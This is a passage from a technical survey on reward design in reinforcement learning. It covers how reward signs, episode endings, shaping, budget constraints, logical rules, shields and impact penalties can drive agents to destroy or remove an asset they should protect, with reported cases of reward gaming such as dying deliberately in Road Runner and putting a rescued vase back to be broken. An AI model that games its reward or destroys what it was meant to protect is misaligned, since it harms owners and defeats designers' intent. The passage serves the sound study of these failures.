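In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result for an agent's own death. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run, and a simpler relative that knows its environment from the start. They define death as receiving no further observations or rewards. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with zero reward, even though nobody specified that reward.

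For the agent that knows its environment, assume that at least one available action has a non-zero value. An action that leads to certain death has a value of exactly zero, because it brings no further rewards. If all rewards are zero or above, no action can have a negative value, so the action with a non-zero value must have a positive one, and the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Moving the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to a range of −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

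A fatal action has no cost in this model, because the agent dies before the next reward arrives. When the cost *C* and the absence score *a* are both zero, the earlier condition for removal, *C* < (*a* − *g*)/(1 − γ), reduces to *g* < 0, which is the result for negative rewards.

The proof relies only on the fact that rewards stop, so it also applies when losing the asset ends the episode. It does not apply when the episode continues after the loss. Suppose the agent also earns 3 points per step from other work. If the task continues after removal, the agent earns those points either way, and scores 50 for guarding and 58 for removal. It removes the asset because the protective term is negative, even though its total reward is positive on almost every step. If removal ends the episode, the agent also loses the other work and scores only 1, so guarding is much better. The designer therefore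 has to check the sign of the total reward if losing the asset ends the episode, and the sign of the protective term if it does not.

Learning also works differently, because AIXI can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues show that each step it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe, even if they are not, and that its estimate of the risk on the path it takes falls to zero. An agent that destroys an asset can still observe the effect on its reward. Even if the episode ends, the training program usually starts another, so the agent can try destroying the asset thousands of times and learn that this earns more reward.

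### Survival bias and termination bias

Most of the experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a reward written by a designer. In the adversarial version, a program called the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that a given step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward the more expert-like its steps appear. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, and log *D*, which is never positive. Neither formula assigns a reward to the end of an episode, so it scores zero. The first formula therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the episode going (survival bias), and the second gives it a reason to finish the episode (termination bias).

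*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Under the positive formula, these two moves earn about 0.3 and 0.48. An agent that reaches the second state can instead step back to the first, for a reward near zero, and then repeat the expert's route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the agent earns more by delaying the goal.

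They also tested the effect of the reward's sign separately from anything the agent might learn from the expert. They fixed the discriminator at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward, and trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. Its episodes end when it falls into a bad position. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The constant reward was a presence reward for staying upright, which was a large part of what the robot needed to do in this task.

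The same formula failed on tasks that an agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block on a table, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent with the positive formula did not learn to imitate them at all. Kostrikov and colleagues then treated what follows the end of an episode as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, and the agent quickly learned both tasks. They also tried adding the end state's whole value as a single reward, much like the final penalty above. This is equivalent in theory, but it made training much less stable.

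*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) discusses tasks that can end in more than one way. Its motivating example is an agent that breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up. Breaking the glass ends the episode, so an agent that loses points on every step has a reason to break it.

The experiments used five small grid worlds. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door and a key, only reaching the goal ended the episode. The third had four doors, and opening any of them ended the episode, but only opening the red one counted as success. In the fourth, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door always ended the episode. The fifth had a goal and some lava, and touching either ended the episode. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, out of 20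 for each of three training runs.

| Reward | Empty room | Key | Four doors | Two doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, untrained discriminator | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

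The agents with positive rewards almost never finished and instead continued until time ran out. An agent with a constant negative reward solved the empty room perfectly without learning anything from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. When there were four doors, the same agent went to the nearest one. Jena and colleagues report its success rate as 0.25 in their text, the rate expected by chance, but as 0.38 in their table.

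The method of Kostrikov and colleagues did poorly in the task with four doors, though Jena and colleagues used their own version of it, with a different learning algorithm. The method learns one reward for the end state, however the agent got there, so opening the wrong door can earn the same reward as opening the right one. A designer who gives the same score whenever an asset disappears has the same problem if the asset can also leave the task properly, such as when the agent delivers it to its owner.

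The last row uses the difference of the two formulas, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which can be positive or negative. It did best, and Jena and colleagues argue that it removes both biases because it rewards steps like the expert's and penalizes steps unlike them. Their argument assumes the discriminator is always right. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that early in training, when the agent is still clumsy and the discriminator easily tells it from the expert, this formula gives mostly negative rewards, and agents learn to end episodes early. The two findings are compatible because the expert finishes as soon as it can in all five grid worlds, so a leftover tendency to finish early would do less harm there than in a task where the agent should keep something alive.

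In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests that isolate the bias. Both have three states and last at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test, where the best policy is to stay, and −1 in the other, where the best policy is to leave. They tried three published implementations of the same imitation algorithm, with 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random behaviour when leaving was right. The third had the opposite pattern. A designer who downloads one of these implementations also gets its bias, and would not notice it in a task where the bias happened to favour the right behaviour.

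### Dying to play the level again

An ending can also lead to positive reward. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe a known exploit in the video game *Road Runner*, in which the player collects points while a coyote gives chase. Agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on the first level so that they repeat part of it. They earn more points this way than they would on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

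These agents avoid the second level because dying lets them earn a stretch of easy points again, not because they are escaping a penalty. In the terms used here, the absence score is positive. Something similar could happen to an asset that its owner restores after every loss. If an agent earns points for each stage of setting up a server, it can destroy the finished server and earn them all again. A smaller condition penalty would not help, because the penalty does not cause the destruction. Saunders and colleagues trained a program to block fatal moves, but they warn that an agent may find ways of dying that do not resemble the program's training examples.

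### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is known as shaping. They might, for example, reward it for each step towards a safer state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this can be done without changing the best policy. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

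F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This addition does not change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The reason is that almost everything in the sum cancels. On the first step the agent receives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). On the second it receives γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and discounting multiplies this by γ, which gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same happens to each later potential except the last, so after N steps the total is

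γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. If the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Suppose a designer gives a present asset, which is always at some risk, a potential of −5 and an absent asset a potential of 0. In an endless task, this shaping favors neither removing the asset nor keeping it, even though removal raises the potential. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that removes the asset earns 5 at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that keeps it earns 0.95 × (−5) + 5 = 0.25 on every step, which also adds up to 5 after discounting.

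### The potential at the end of an episode

If the episode stops after ten steps, keeping the asset yields only ten shaping rewards of 0.25, worth 2.01 after discounting, while removing it still yields 5. The difference of 2.99 is the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which is no longer negligible and can change the best policy. Suppose that without shaping, removal has a return of −6 and guarding for ten steps has a return of −4.01, so the agent should guard. With the shaping rewards added, the returns are −1 for removal and −2.01 for guarding, so the agent removes the asset.

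In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) traced the problem to this term and corrected it by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. In the ten-step episode, the agent that keeps the asset then receives 5 on its last step instead of 0.25. After discounting, that final reward is worth 3.15 and the nine before it total 1.85, so the sum is again 5. With a penalty of 6 for removal, guarding now scores 0.99 and removal −1, so the agent guards the asset.

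In Grześ's own example, entering one final state earns nothing and entering another earns 100, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. Shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly chooses the first whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but explains that this fails because the leftover term then comes from the state just before the end. In the ten-step episode, leaving out that reward would leave the agent that keeps the asset with 1.85.

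The correction applies to every state in which an episode can stop, including one where time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

It also explains why adding a constant can sometimes do harm. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding *c* to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of *c*/(γ − 1), except that the potential has to be zero at the end. For a constant of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the potential is −20, so a correct final step adds 20 instead of 1. Removal in the earlier table would then score 18 instead of −1, the same as in the task that never ends. Kobayashi cites the shaping theorem to argue that the pendulum offsets should leave the best policy unchanged, but the theorem does not cover them without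 that correction to the final step.

### What shaping can do for an asset

Correct shaping gives the agent no motive to destroy the asset and no lasting motive to protect it. In the original example, the potentials of −5 and 0 raise the return from guarding to −5, from neglect to −15 and from removal to 3, so removal remains the best policy, as it was before shaping.

Reversing the potentials does not help. If a present asset has a potential of 0 and an absent one −5, the agent loses 4.75 when it removes the asset. It then gains 0.25 on every later step, and the discounted total of those gains is 4.75, which cancels the loss. If removal ends the episode, the correction sets the final potential to zero, so removal carries no fine. A designer could ignore the correction and leave the final potential at −5, which would fine the agent 4.75. That is too small in the example, where the potential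 would have to be below about −8.4 to make guarding the best policy. This can work, but only because it breaks the rule that makes shaping neutral and so amounts to a one-off fine.

Shaping does affect an agent that is still learning. Removal brings an immediate reward of 5 under the first pair of potentials and −4.75 under the second, so an agent that has not yet seen the later rewards may be drawn towards removal or away from it. Müller and Kudenko explain that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are, and experience gradually overrides those estimates. Shaping also does not reliably speed up learning. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the theoretically best potential, the true value of each square. An agent whose initial estimates were zero learned the route quickly, but agents that started from 1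 or −1 had not settled on it after 100,000 training steps.

### Paying for each reduction in risk

A simpler scheme gives the agent a bonus whenever the risk to the asset falls and no penalty when the risk rises. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. Grześ describes the usual pattern, in which an agent that is rewarded for entering a region and not penalized for leaving can gain reward by repeatedly going in and out.

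In the example, let the risk equal the damage per step, which is 1 for an unguarded asset, 0.2 for a guarded one and 0 for one that no longer exists. The asset starts unguarded. The table adds a third option, guarding on every other step.

| Policy | Bonus of 1 per unit of risk removed | Bonus of 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on every step | −9.2 | −8.4 |
| Guard on every other step | −6.7 | 1.5 |
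| Remove | −1 | 0 |

An agent that always guards collects the bonus once, for reducing the risk from 1 to 0.2. Removing the asset reduces the risk from 1 to 0 and earns a slightly larger bonus, so the original problem gets a little worse. At the higher rate, the best policy is to stop and resume guarding forever, much as the StarCraft agents let enemy shields recover before striking. The asset survives, but it is unguarded half the time.

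A potential equal to minus the risk times the bonus rate would penalize the agent for each rise in risk as well as reward it for each fall. The agent would then gain nothing overall by dropping the guard. The potential would add the same amount to every policy's return, so the agent would go back to removing the asset.

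## Safety constraints and logical rules that an absent object satisfies

All the methods so far protect the asset through the reward, so the agent can accept damage in exchange for less effort or other gains. A designer who doesn't want that trade can instead limit total damage and have the agent maximise its reward within that limit.

The usual way to write this is as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task with states, actions and rewards, and the constrained version adds a cost on each step and a budget *d* for the total. The agent then has to

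maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where r is the reward on each step, c is the cost, and E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard form for safety requirements. They argue that a designer who uses a penalty cannot tell before training which weight will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A budget lets the designer state the limit directly.

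Many algorithms then turn the budget back into a penalty, with a weight that they learn. They look for the policy that maximises

return − λ × (total cost − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. While the total cost is over budget, the algorithm raises λ, and when the cost is under budget it lowers λ again. The multiplier does the same job as the weight *w* on damage in the first section, except that the algorithm adjusts it instead of the designer.

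### A budget that only removal can meet

In the worked example, let damage be the cost and leave everything else in the reward.

| Policy | Return without damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | −6 | 4 |
| Neglect | 0 | 20 |
| Remove | −2 | 0 |

With a damage budget of 2, removal is the only policy in the table that satisfies the constraint. The agent can delay removal, for instance by guarding the asset for 13 steps first, which brings total damage to 1.95. But any policy that never removes the asset results in damage of at least 4, so every policy within the budget eventually destroys the asset, or at least has some probability of doing so.

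Loosening the budget doesn't protect the asset. Removing the asset earns a higher return and causes less damage than guarding it, so guarding isn't the best policy under any budget. With a budget of 4, which guarding would meet exactly, the agent earns a higher return by neglecting the asset for four steps and then removing it.

When the loss from removal rises to 12, as in the first section, guarding the asset becomes the best policy under a budget of 4. If the designer then tightens the budget to 2 to protect the asset better, the agent has to destroy it. A constraint is more dangerous than a penalty here because the agent is not allowed to weigh reward against it. A large enough loss from removal always deters the agent under a penalty, but under a budget of 2 even a loss of 1,000 would not.

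Suppose the multiplier λ starts at zero in training. The agent neglects the asset, damage is far over budget, and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.375, the agent starts guarding, but total damage is still 4, so λ keeps rising. Above 1.5, the agent removes the asset. Damage drops to zero, λ gradually falls, and the agent ends up switching between guarding and removal. The algorithm raises the damage weight automatically, whereas in the first section a designer caused the destruction by doubling it.

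### Adding a constraint on presence

The designer can add a second cost of 1 for each step on which the asset is missing, with a budget of zero. A limit on a network defender's downtime would be one such constraint. Removing the asset then breaks the second constraint, while guarding or neglecting it still breaks the first. No policy satisfies both constraints, so the problem is infeasible.

That answer is useful because it shows the designer that this agent cannot keep the asset and also keep its damage down to 2. The designer has to allow damage of 4, find a better way of guarding, or accept the loss of the asset. A learning algorithm shows this only indirectly. As long as the agent guards, the multiplier on damage keeps rising. If the agent switches to removal, the multiplier on absence rises until the agent switches back. So if the multipliers never settle, the demands may conflict.

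The absence budget has to be zero or very close to it, because discounting shrinks late losses. With a damage budget of 3.9 and an absence budget of 1, the agent can guard the asset for 59 steps and then destroy it. It can also destroy the asset immediately with a probability of 5 per cent, because the constraint applies only to the average.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying the right objective from the reward to the cost function. They reply that algorithms can learn costs from human data, as they can rewards, and that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do helps learning. A rule against hitting people, for example, is useful whatever the agent is building. The asset example supports the objection, because an absent asset still scores zero for damage after damage is moved from the reward to a constraint.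 Human data would correct this only if they included cases in which the asset was gone.

### What the benchmarks charge for

Researchers will notice this failure only if their test environments allow it. In Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their proposal, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. By default, it incurs a cost of 1 on any step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching or moving a vase, a small block that represents a fragile object. Because a vase adds to the cost only when the robot touches or moves it, the robot gains little by getting rid of it. At most, it might avoid some contacts by shoving a vase off a route it uses often.

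*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this collection with more robots and tasks. Its *FreeGeom* documentation page lists separate vase costs for contact, speed and displacement. The displacement cost is the closest to a condition penalty, because it depends on the vase's current position and can continue after the robot has driven away. But in the navigation task with vase costs, only the contact and speed costs are on by default. The documentation sorts objects into fixed, movable and self-moving ones, and Safety-Gymnasium has no class for objects that can be destroyed. Navigation episodes run for 1,000 steps, so breaking something doesn't end them early.

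Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a more recent benchmark, *CRAX*, that is further from the problem because all its costs concern the robot's own behavior: entering hazards, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving a permitted region. They compared seven safe learning methods under a cost limit of 25 per episode, and none was best across all tasks. The methods enforce the limit in different ways, but all of them take the cost function as given, so none would correct one that assigns no cost to an object's absence.

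*Safe Continual World*, a set of robot-arm tasks, does have a penalty that depends on an object's current condition. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) defines the penalty at each step as the current tilt of a coffee mug in degrees, and the episode continues if the mug tips over. An upright mug incurs no penalty, so a missing mug cannot score better than an upright one.

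*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to the worked example. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses health whenever a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what the object can tolerate. An object is completely damaged when its health reaches zero. *OopsieVerse* also shows how to write its tasks as constrained decision processes, with lost health as the cost.

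When an object's health falls from 100 to 40, this cost adds 60 once, while a condition penalty would keep penalizing the missing 60 points on every later step. Since an object has only 100 points to lose, destroying it adds at least as much cost as any amount of wear, and the agent cannot reduce the total by breaking it early. Removing an object without recorded damage, such as by deleting it, would still add no cost, but the household tasks offer no obvious way to do that.

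In one experiment by Balaji and colleagues, a robot arm has to move a cup of water to a goal, and its task reward on each step is minus the remaining distance. The episode ends when the cup arrives, which earns 300 points, or when the health of any tracked object reaches zero. Negative rewards that stopped at a failure taught Kobayashi's robot to overload its motors. Balaji and colleagues avoid this with a large penalty when an object's health reaches zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm stuck with the cup half a unit from the goal would lose 50 points in total, so the penalty would have to be larger than 50. Training with the damage signal raised the share of attempts that succeeded safely from 20 to 100 per cent.

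In another experiment, an arm trained on the task reward alone learned to drop a plate because this brought the plate to its target sooner, and the plate broke as a side effect. Adding a damage penalty raised the share of safe attempts from almost none to more than 80 per cent. Existing robots often cause damage in the same way. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, opened a simulated microwave door in 92 per cent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 per cent.

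Benchmarks like these are good for detecting carelessness and testing whether an algorithm can keep to a budget. An agent that does well on them may still destroy an asset when doing so increases its reward. To test for this, researchers would need an environment where the asset incurs penalties even under the best care, the agent can remove it at little loss of reward, and the episode continues afterwards. They would also need a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counts the loss of the asset.

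### Vacuous satisfaction

Instead of limiting total damage, a designer can state a rule about the whole course of events. The usual language is temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Two rules for protecting an asset sound almost alike:

- Whenever the asset is present, it is undamaged.
- The asset is always present and undamaged.

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the first rule holds on every step without an asset, which is called vacuous satisfaction. An agent that removes an intact asset satisfies the first rule from then on but breaks the second.

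In the worked example, a guarded asset still takes 0.2 damage per step. If that much damage still counts as "undamaged", guarding satisfies both rules. If "undamaged" means no damage at all, only removal satisfies the first rule and nothing satisfies the second, as with a damage budget of 2.

Rules about repair have a related gap. Suppose the agent must eventually repair the asset whenever it is damaged. Removing a damaged asset breaks this rule because the agent can no longer repair it, but removing an intact one satisfies the rule vacuously because no damage can follow. An agent that expects an attack therefore has a reason to remove the asset before the attack begins.

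Vacuity is a familiar problem in formal verification, where engineers use programs to check that a design obeys its specification. For example, a system that never receives a request satisfies the rule that every request is eventually granted, even if it would have ignored one. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, credits the standard way of detecting such cases to Beer, Ben-David and colleagues in 1997 and to Kupferman and Vardi in 2003. That work checked fixed models, whereas Bacchiani applies the idea to policies that an agent has learned.

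### Testing whether a clause did any work

Bacchiani's main example uses FrozenLake, a small grid with a goal and holes. The specification requires the agent to reach the goal, avoid every hole and, if it ever enters an optional square called *act*, visit a square called *reset* later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, so the third requirement applies and is met. The other avoids *act*, so it meets that requirement vacuously. Both routes satisfy the full specification and earn the same reward.

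We can tell the two routes apart by making the clause harder to satisfy and checking whether a successful run still passes. If visiting *reset* were impossible, the third clause would amount to never entering *act*. The route that avoids *act* would still pass, so *reset* made no difference to its success, while the other route would fail. The conditional vacuity score is the share of a policy's successful runs in which the audited part made no difference to success, and it is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

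This test can miss the removal of an asset. In the rule "whenever the asset is present, it is undamaged", the natural part to check is "undamaged". If being undamaged were impossible, the rule would require the asset never to be present. An agent that removes the asset after the first observation fails this stricter rule, because the asset was present at the start. The clause therefore counts as having mattered, even though the agent removed the asset.

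For a rule that the asset must be undamaged whenever it is present, auditing the word "present" works better. The strict version drops that condition and requires the asset to be undamaged on every step. If the program records a missing asset as not undamaged, an agent that kept the asset intact passes the strict version and an agent that removed it fails. The designer then has to read the vacuity score in reverse, because a low score means that the agent relied on the exemption for missing assets.

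On FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained agents 50 times with each of three rewards. The first was the ordinary task reward. The second gave a reward at the end of a run only if the run satisfied the specification. The third added potential-based shaping to the second, which doesn't change which policies are best. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with the second reward had vacuity scores 0.237 higher on average than similarly successful policies. Agents with shaping scored 0.165 lower than such policies, and those with the task reward showed no clear difference. The map did not force agents to avoid *act*, since a route through *act* was equally good. The way the reward guided agents among equally good policies therefore partly determined what they learned about the clause.

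In a taxi task, by contrast, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required a visit to a maintenance point. The agents therefore satisfied the specification without showing that they would make the visit when required. If agents could have learned to avoid the triggering situation, Bacchiani advises adding tests that force it to occur.

### Why weakening a rule can mislead

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training a new agent and comparing it with the original can mislead a designer about whether the clause influences training. Suppose one rule implies another, and some policy satisfies the stronger rule with certainty. That policy must also satisfy the weaker rule, so if the reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the rule, it earns the highest possible reward under both. Any difference between the two agents may then come from which of several equally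 good policies each happened to learn.

An asset that is always present and undamaged also satisfies the weaker rule, which requires only that it be undamaged whenever it is present. If the agent can keep the asset undamaged with certainty, guarding it and removing it satisfy the weaker rule equally well. An agent trained on that rule may happen to guard the asset, and the designer may conclude that the rule didn't need to require presence. If a later version also loses reward for effort, removal gives the higher return, because it reduces the agent's return by 2 while guarding reduces it by 6.

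Many published rules are unsuitable for this experiment. Bacchiani examined 173 specifications from two earlier projects, without training agents on them, and found 4,526 places where a researcher could try to weaken part of a formula. Only 631 passed a basic screen. The screen flagged 3,482 because the change would coincide with a change elsewhere in the formula, and 1,297 because the whole formula depended on that part outright. Some were flagged for both reasons. The screen checks whether the experiment would be valid, so these figures don't show that agents satisfied the other rules vacuously.

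A better-designed comparison did find an effect of training. Bacchiani gave one group of agents a rule that required them to enter *act* and another a rule that forbade it. Both rules could be satisfied and allowed the same task reward, but neither implied the other. The two groups learned clearly different behaviour. All these tests used small environments in which Bacchiani could calculate the best policies exactly. The tests were audits of clauses in general, and none involved an agent destroying an object to satisfy a rule about it.

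### Shields

A designer can also enforce a rule directly, by blocking actions that would break it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the program that does this a shield. They build it in advance from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. In both versions it interferes as little as possible.

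A program builds the shield by treating the task as a game against the environment. It rules out any state from which the environment could eventually force a violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge. Accounting for later violations makes shields effective, but they enforce only the rule they are given.

Suppose the rule limits an asset's damage to 0.2 whenever the asset is present. The shield blocks neglect and permits both guarding and removal. If the reward leaves out damage, the agent loses 6 by guarding and 2 by removing, so it removes the asset. If the rule allows no damage at all, the shield blocks guarding too. Removal is then the only action left, so the shield forces even an agent that would have guarded the asset to destroy it. If this stricter rule also requires the asset to be present, the shield would have to block removal as well,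 so no safe strategy exists and the designer cannot build a shield for the rule.

Probabilistic shields can have the same effect. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation within the next few steps. It blocks any action that is too much riskier than the safest one available, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. Suppose a guarded asset has a 1 per cent chance of damage on each step. If the agent cannot remove the asset, guarding is the safest action and the shield allows it. If the agent can remove the asset by destroying it, doing so carries no risk under the rule, and a shield with a strict enough threshold blocks guarding.

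Even a shield with the right rule may have to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Shielded agents performed better during training, but when the shield was removed afterward, they behaved less safely in most experiments than agents that had trained without one. An agent that can't take unsafe actions doesn't experience their consequences. The researchers tried giving agents a negative reward for each blocked action, but this did not reliably solve the problem.

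## Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

Constraints, logical rules and shields protect only what the designer specified. An impact penalty is meant to cover what the designer left out, by reducing an agent's reward when it changes the world a lot, whatever the change is. Destroying something is usually a large change. The penalty does not depend on the asset's condition, so the agent cannot avoid it by destroying the asset so that nothing is left to damage.

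Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state with which the penalty compares the actual state of the world, and the deviation measure puts a number on the difference. On each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the ordinary reward, s the actual state, s′ the baseline state, d the deviation measure and β a weight. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty, but a constraint against irreversible changes would rule out omelettes at any reward. An agent that would save only a few steps by walking through a vase gains too little to make up for the penalty.

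### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third, the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing on that step.

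In the worked example, let the deviation be 1 on any step when the baseline contains the asset and the actual world does not. An unguarded asset is damaged but survives, so the starting-state and inaction baselines both contain it. With either baseline, an agent that removes the asset loses β on every step. The impact penalty is then the same as an absence charge, and β must exceed 0.4 to deter removal.

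Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses β only on the step when it removes the asset. After that, the asset is missing whether or not the agent acts, so there is no deviation to penalize. A single penalty deters removal only if β exceeds 8, and this threshold rises with the discount factor.

This measure works because it mentions the asset, but a designer who could write it could also write a penalty for the asset's absence. A general-purpose measure should therefore be tested on whether it detects the loss of an object that nobody named.

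### Counting what the agent can still reach

The simplest general measure, unreachability, is how hard it would be to get from the current state s back to the baseline state s′. It equals 1 − R(s; s′), where R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. R(x; y) is γᵣᴺ if the agent needs at least N steps to get from x to y, and 0 if it can never get there. Here γᵣ is a separate discount factor. If it is set to 1, R depends only on whether the agent can reach y, regardless of how many steps it takes.

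The measure's main weakness is that it can't go above 1. Suppose an agent looks after ten servers and its task requires it to permanently delete one. The agent can then no longer return to the baseline, so the measure is already at its maximum, and deleting the other nine servers doesn't increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, takes every possible state x into account:

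d(s; s′) = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach states in general, and ignores any that have become easier to reach. Ten servers that can each be present or deleted have 1,024 possible combinations, and at the start the agent can reach all of them. After one deletion it can reach 512, so without discounting the measure is 0.5. After two deletions it can reach 256, and the measure is 0.75. The measure is higher for ten lost servers than for one, but the tenth deletion adds only 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. That would help here, although someone would have to specify those states.

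They compared the measures in a small grid world from Leike and colleagues' safety tests, where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither choice allows an exact return to the starting state, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability penalty was therefore the same for both, and agents trained with it pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer route.

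Reachability depends on what the agent can do, which may differ from what the owner can do. If the agent locks the customer database but can unlock it, the agent can still reach every state it could reach before, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero even though the owner cannot use the database.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues also built a test in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will fall off and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. Under the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to be broken. The researchers call this offsetting.

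If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. The inaction baseline therefore contains a broken vase after a few steps, and the agent is penalized on every remaining step that the vase stays intact. By then the agent has its 50 points and cannot lose them. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks, the world matches the baseline again, and the penalty ends.

Relative reachability has this effect because of discounting, even though it counts only what has become harder to reach and a rescued vase opens up possibilities. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so all the states with a broken vase are close by. An agent with an intact vase would have to break it first, so those states are slightly further away, and the agent loses reward for the extra distance. Without discounting, the distance doesn't matter, and agents trained on the undiscounted version left the vase alone.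 Offsetting came back when the measure counted gains as well as losses, because only an agent with an intact vase can reach the states that contain one.

The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best score on a performance function hidden from the agent. A designer in practice has no such score to tune with, so the successes somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred even with the best of the eight weights.

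Every penalty with the stepwise baseline kept the vase safe. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing on the next step, so there is no deviation and no reason to put it back. The starting-state baseline also worked, because the vase was intact at the start.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) suggests a repair that keeps the inaction baseline. The designer can give the agent a point on every step when the vase is intact, instead of rewarding the rescue once. With this presence reward, an agent that puts the vase back loses the remaining points.

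### What the stepwise baseline misses

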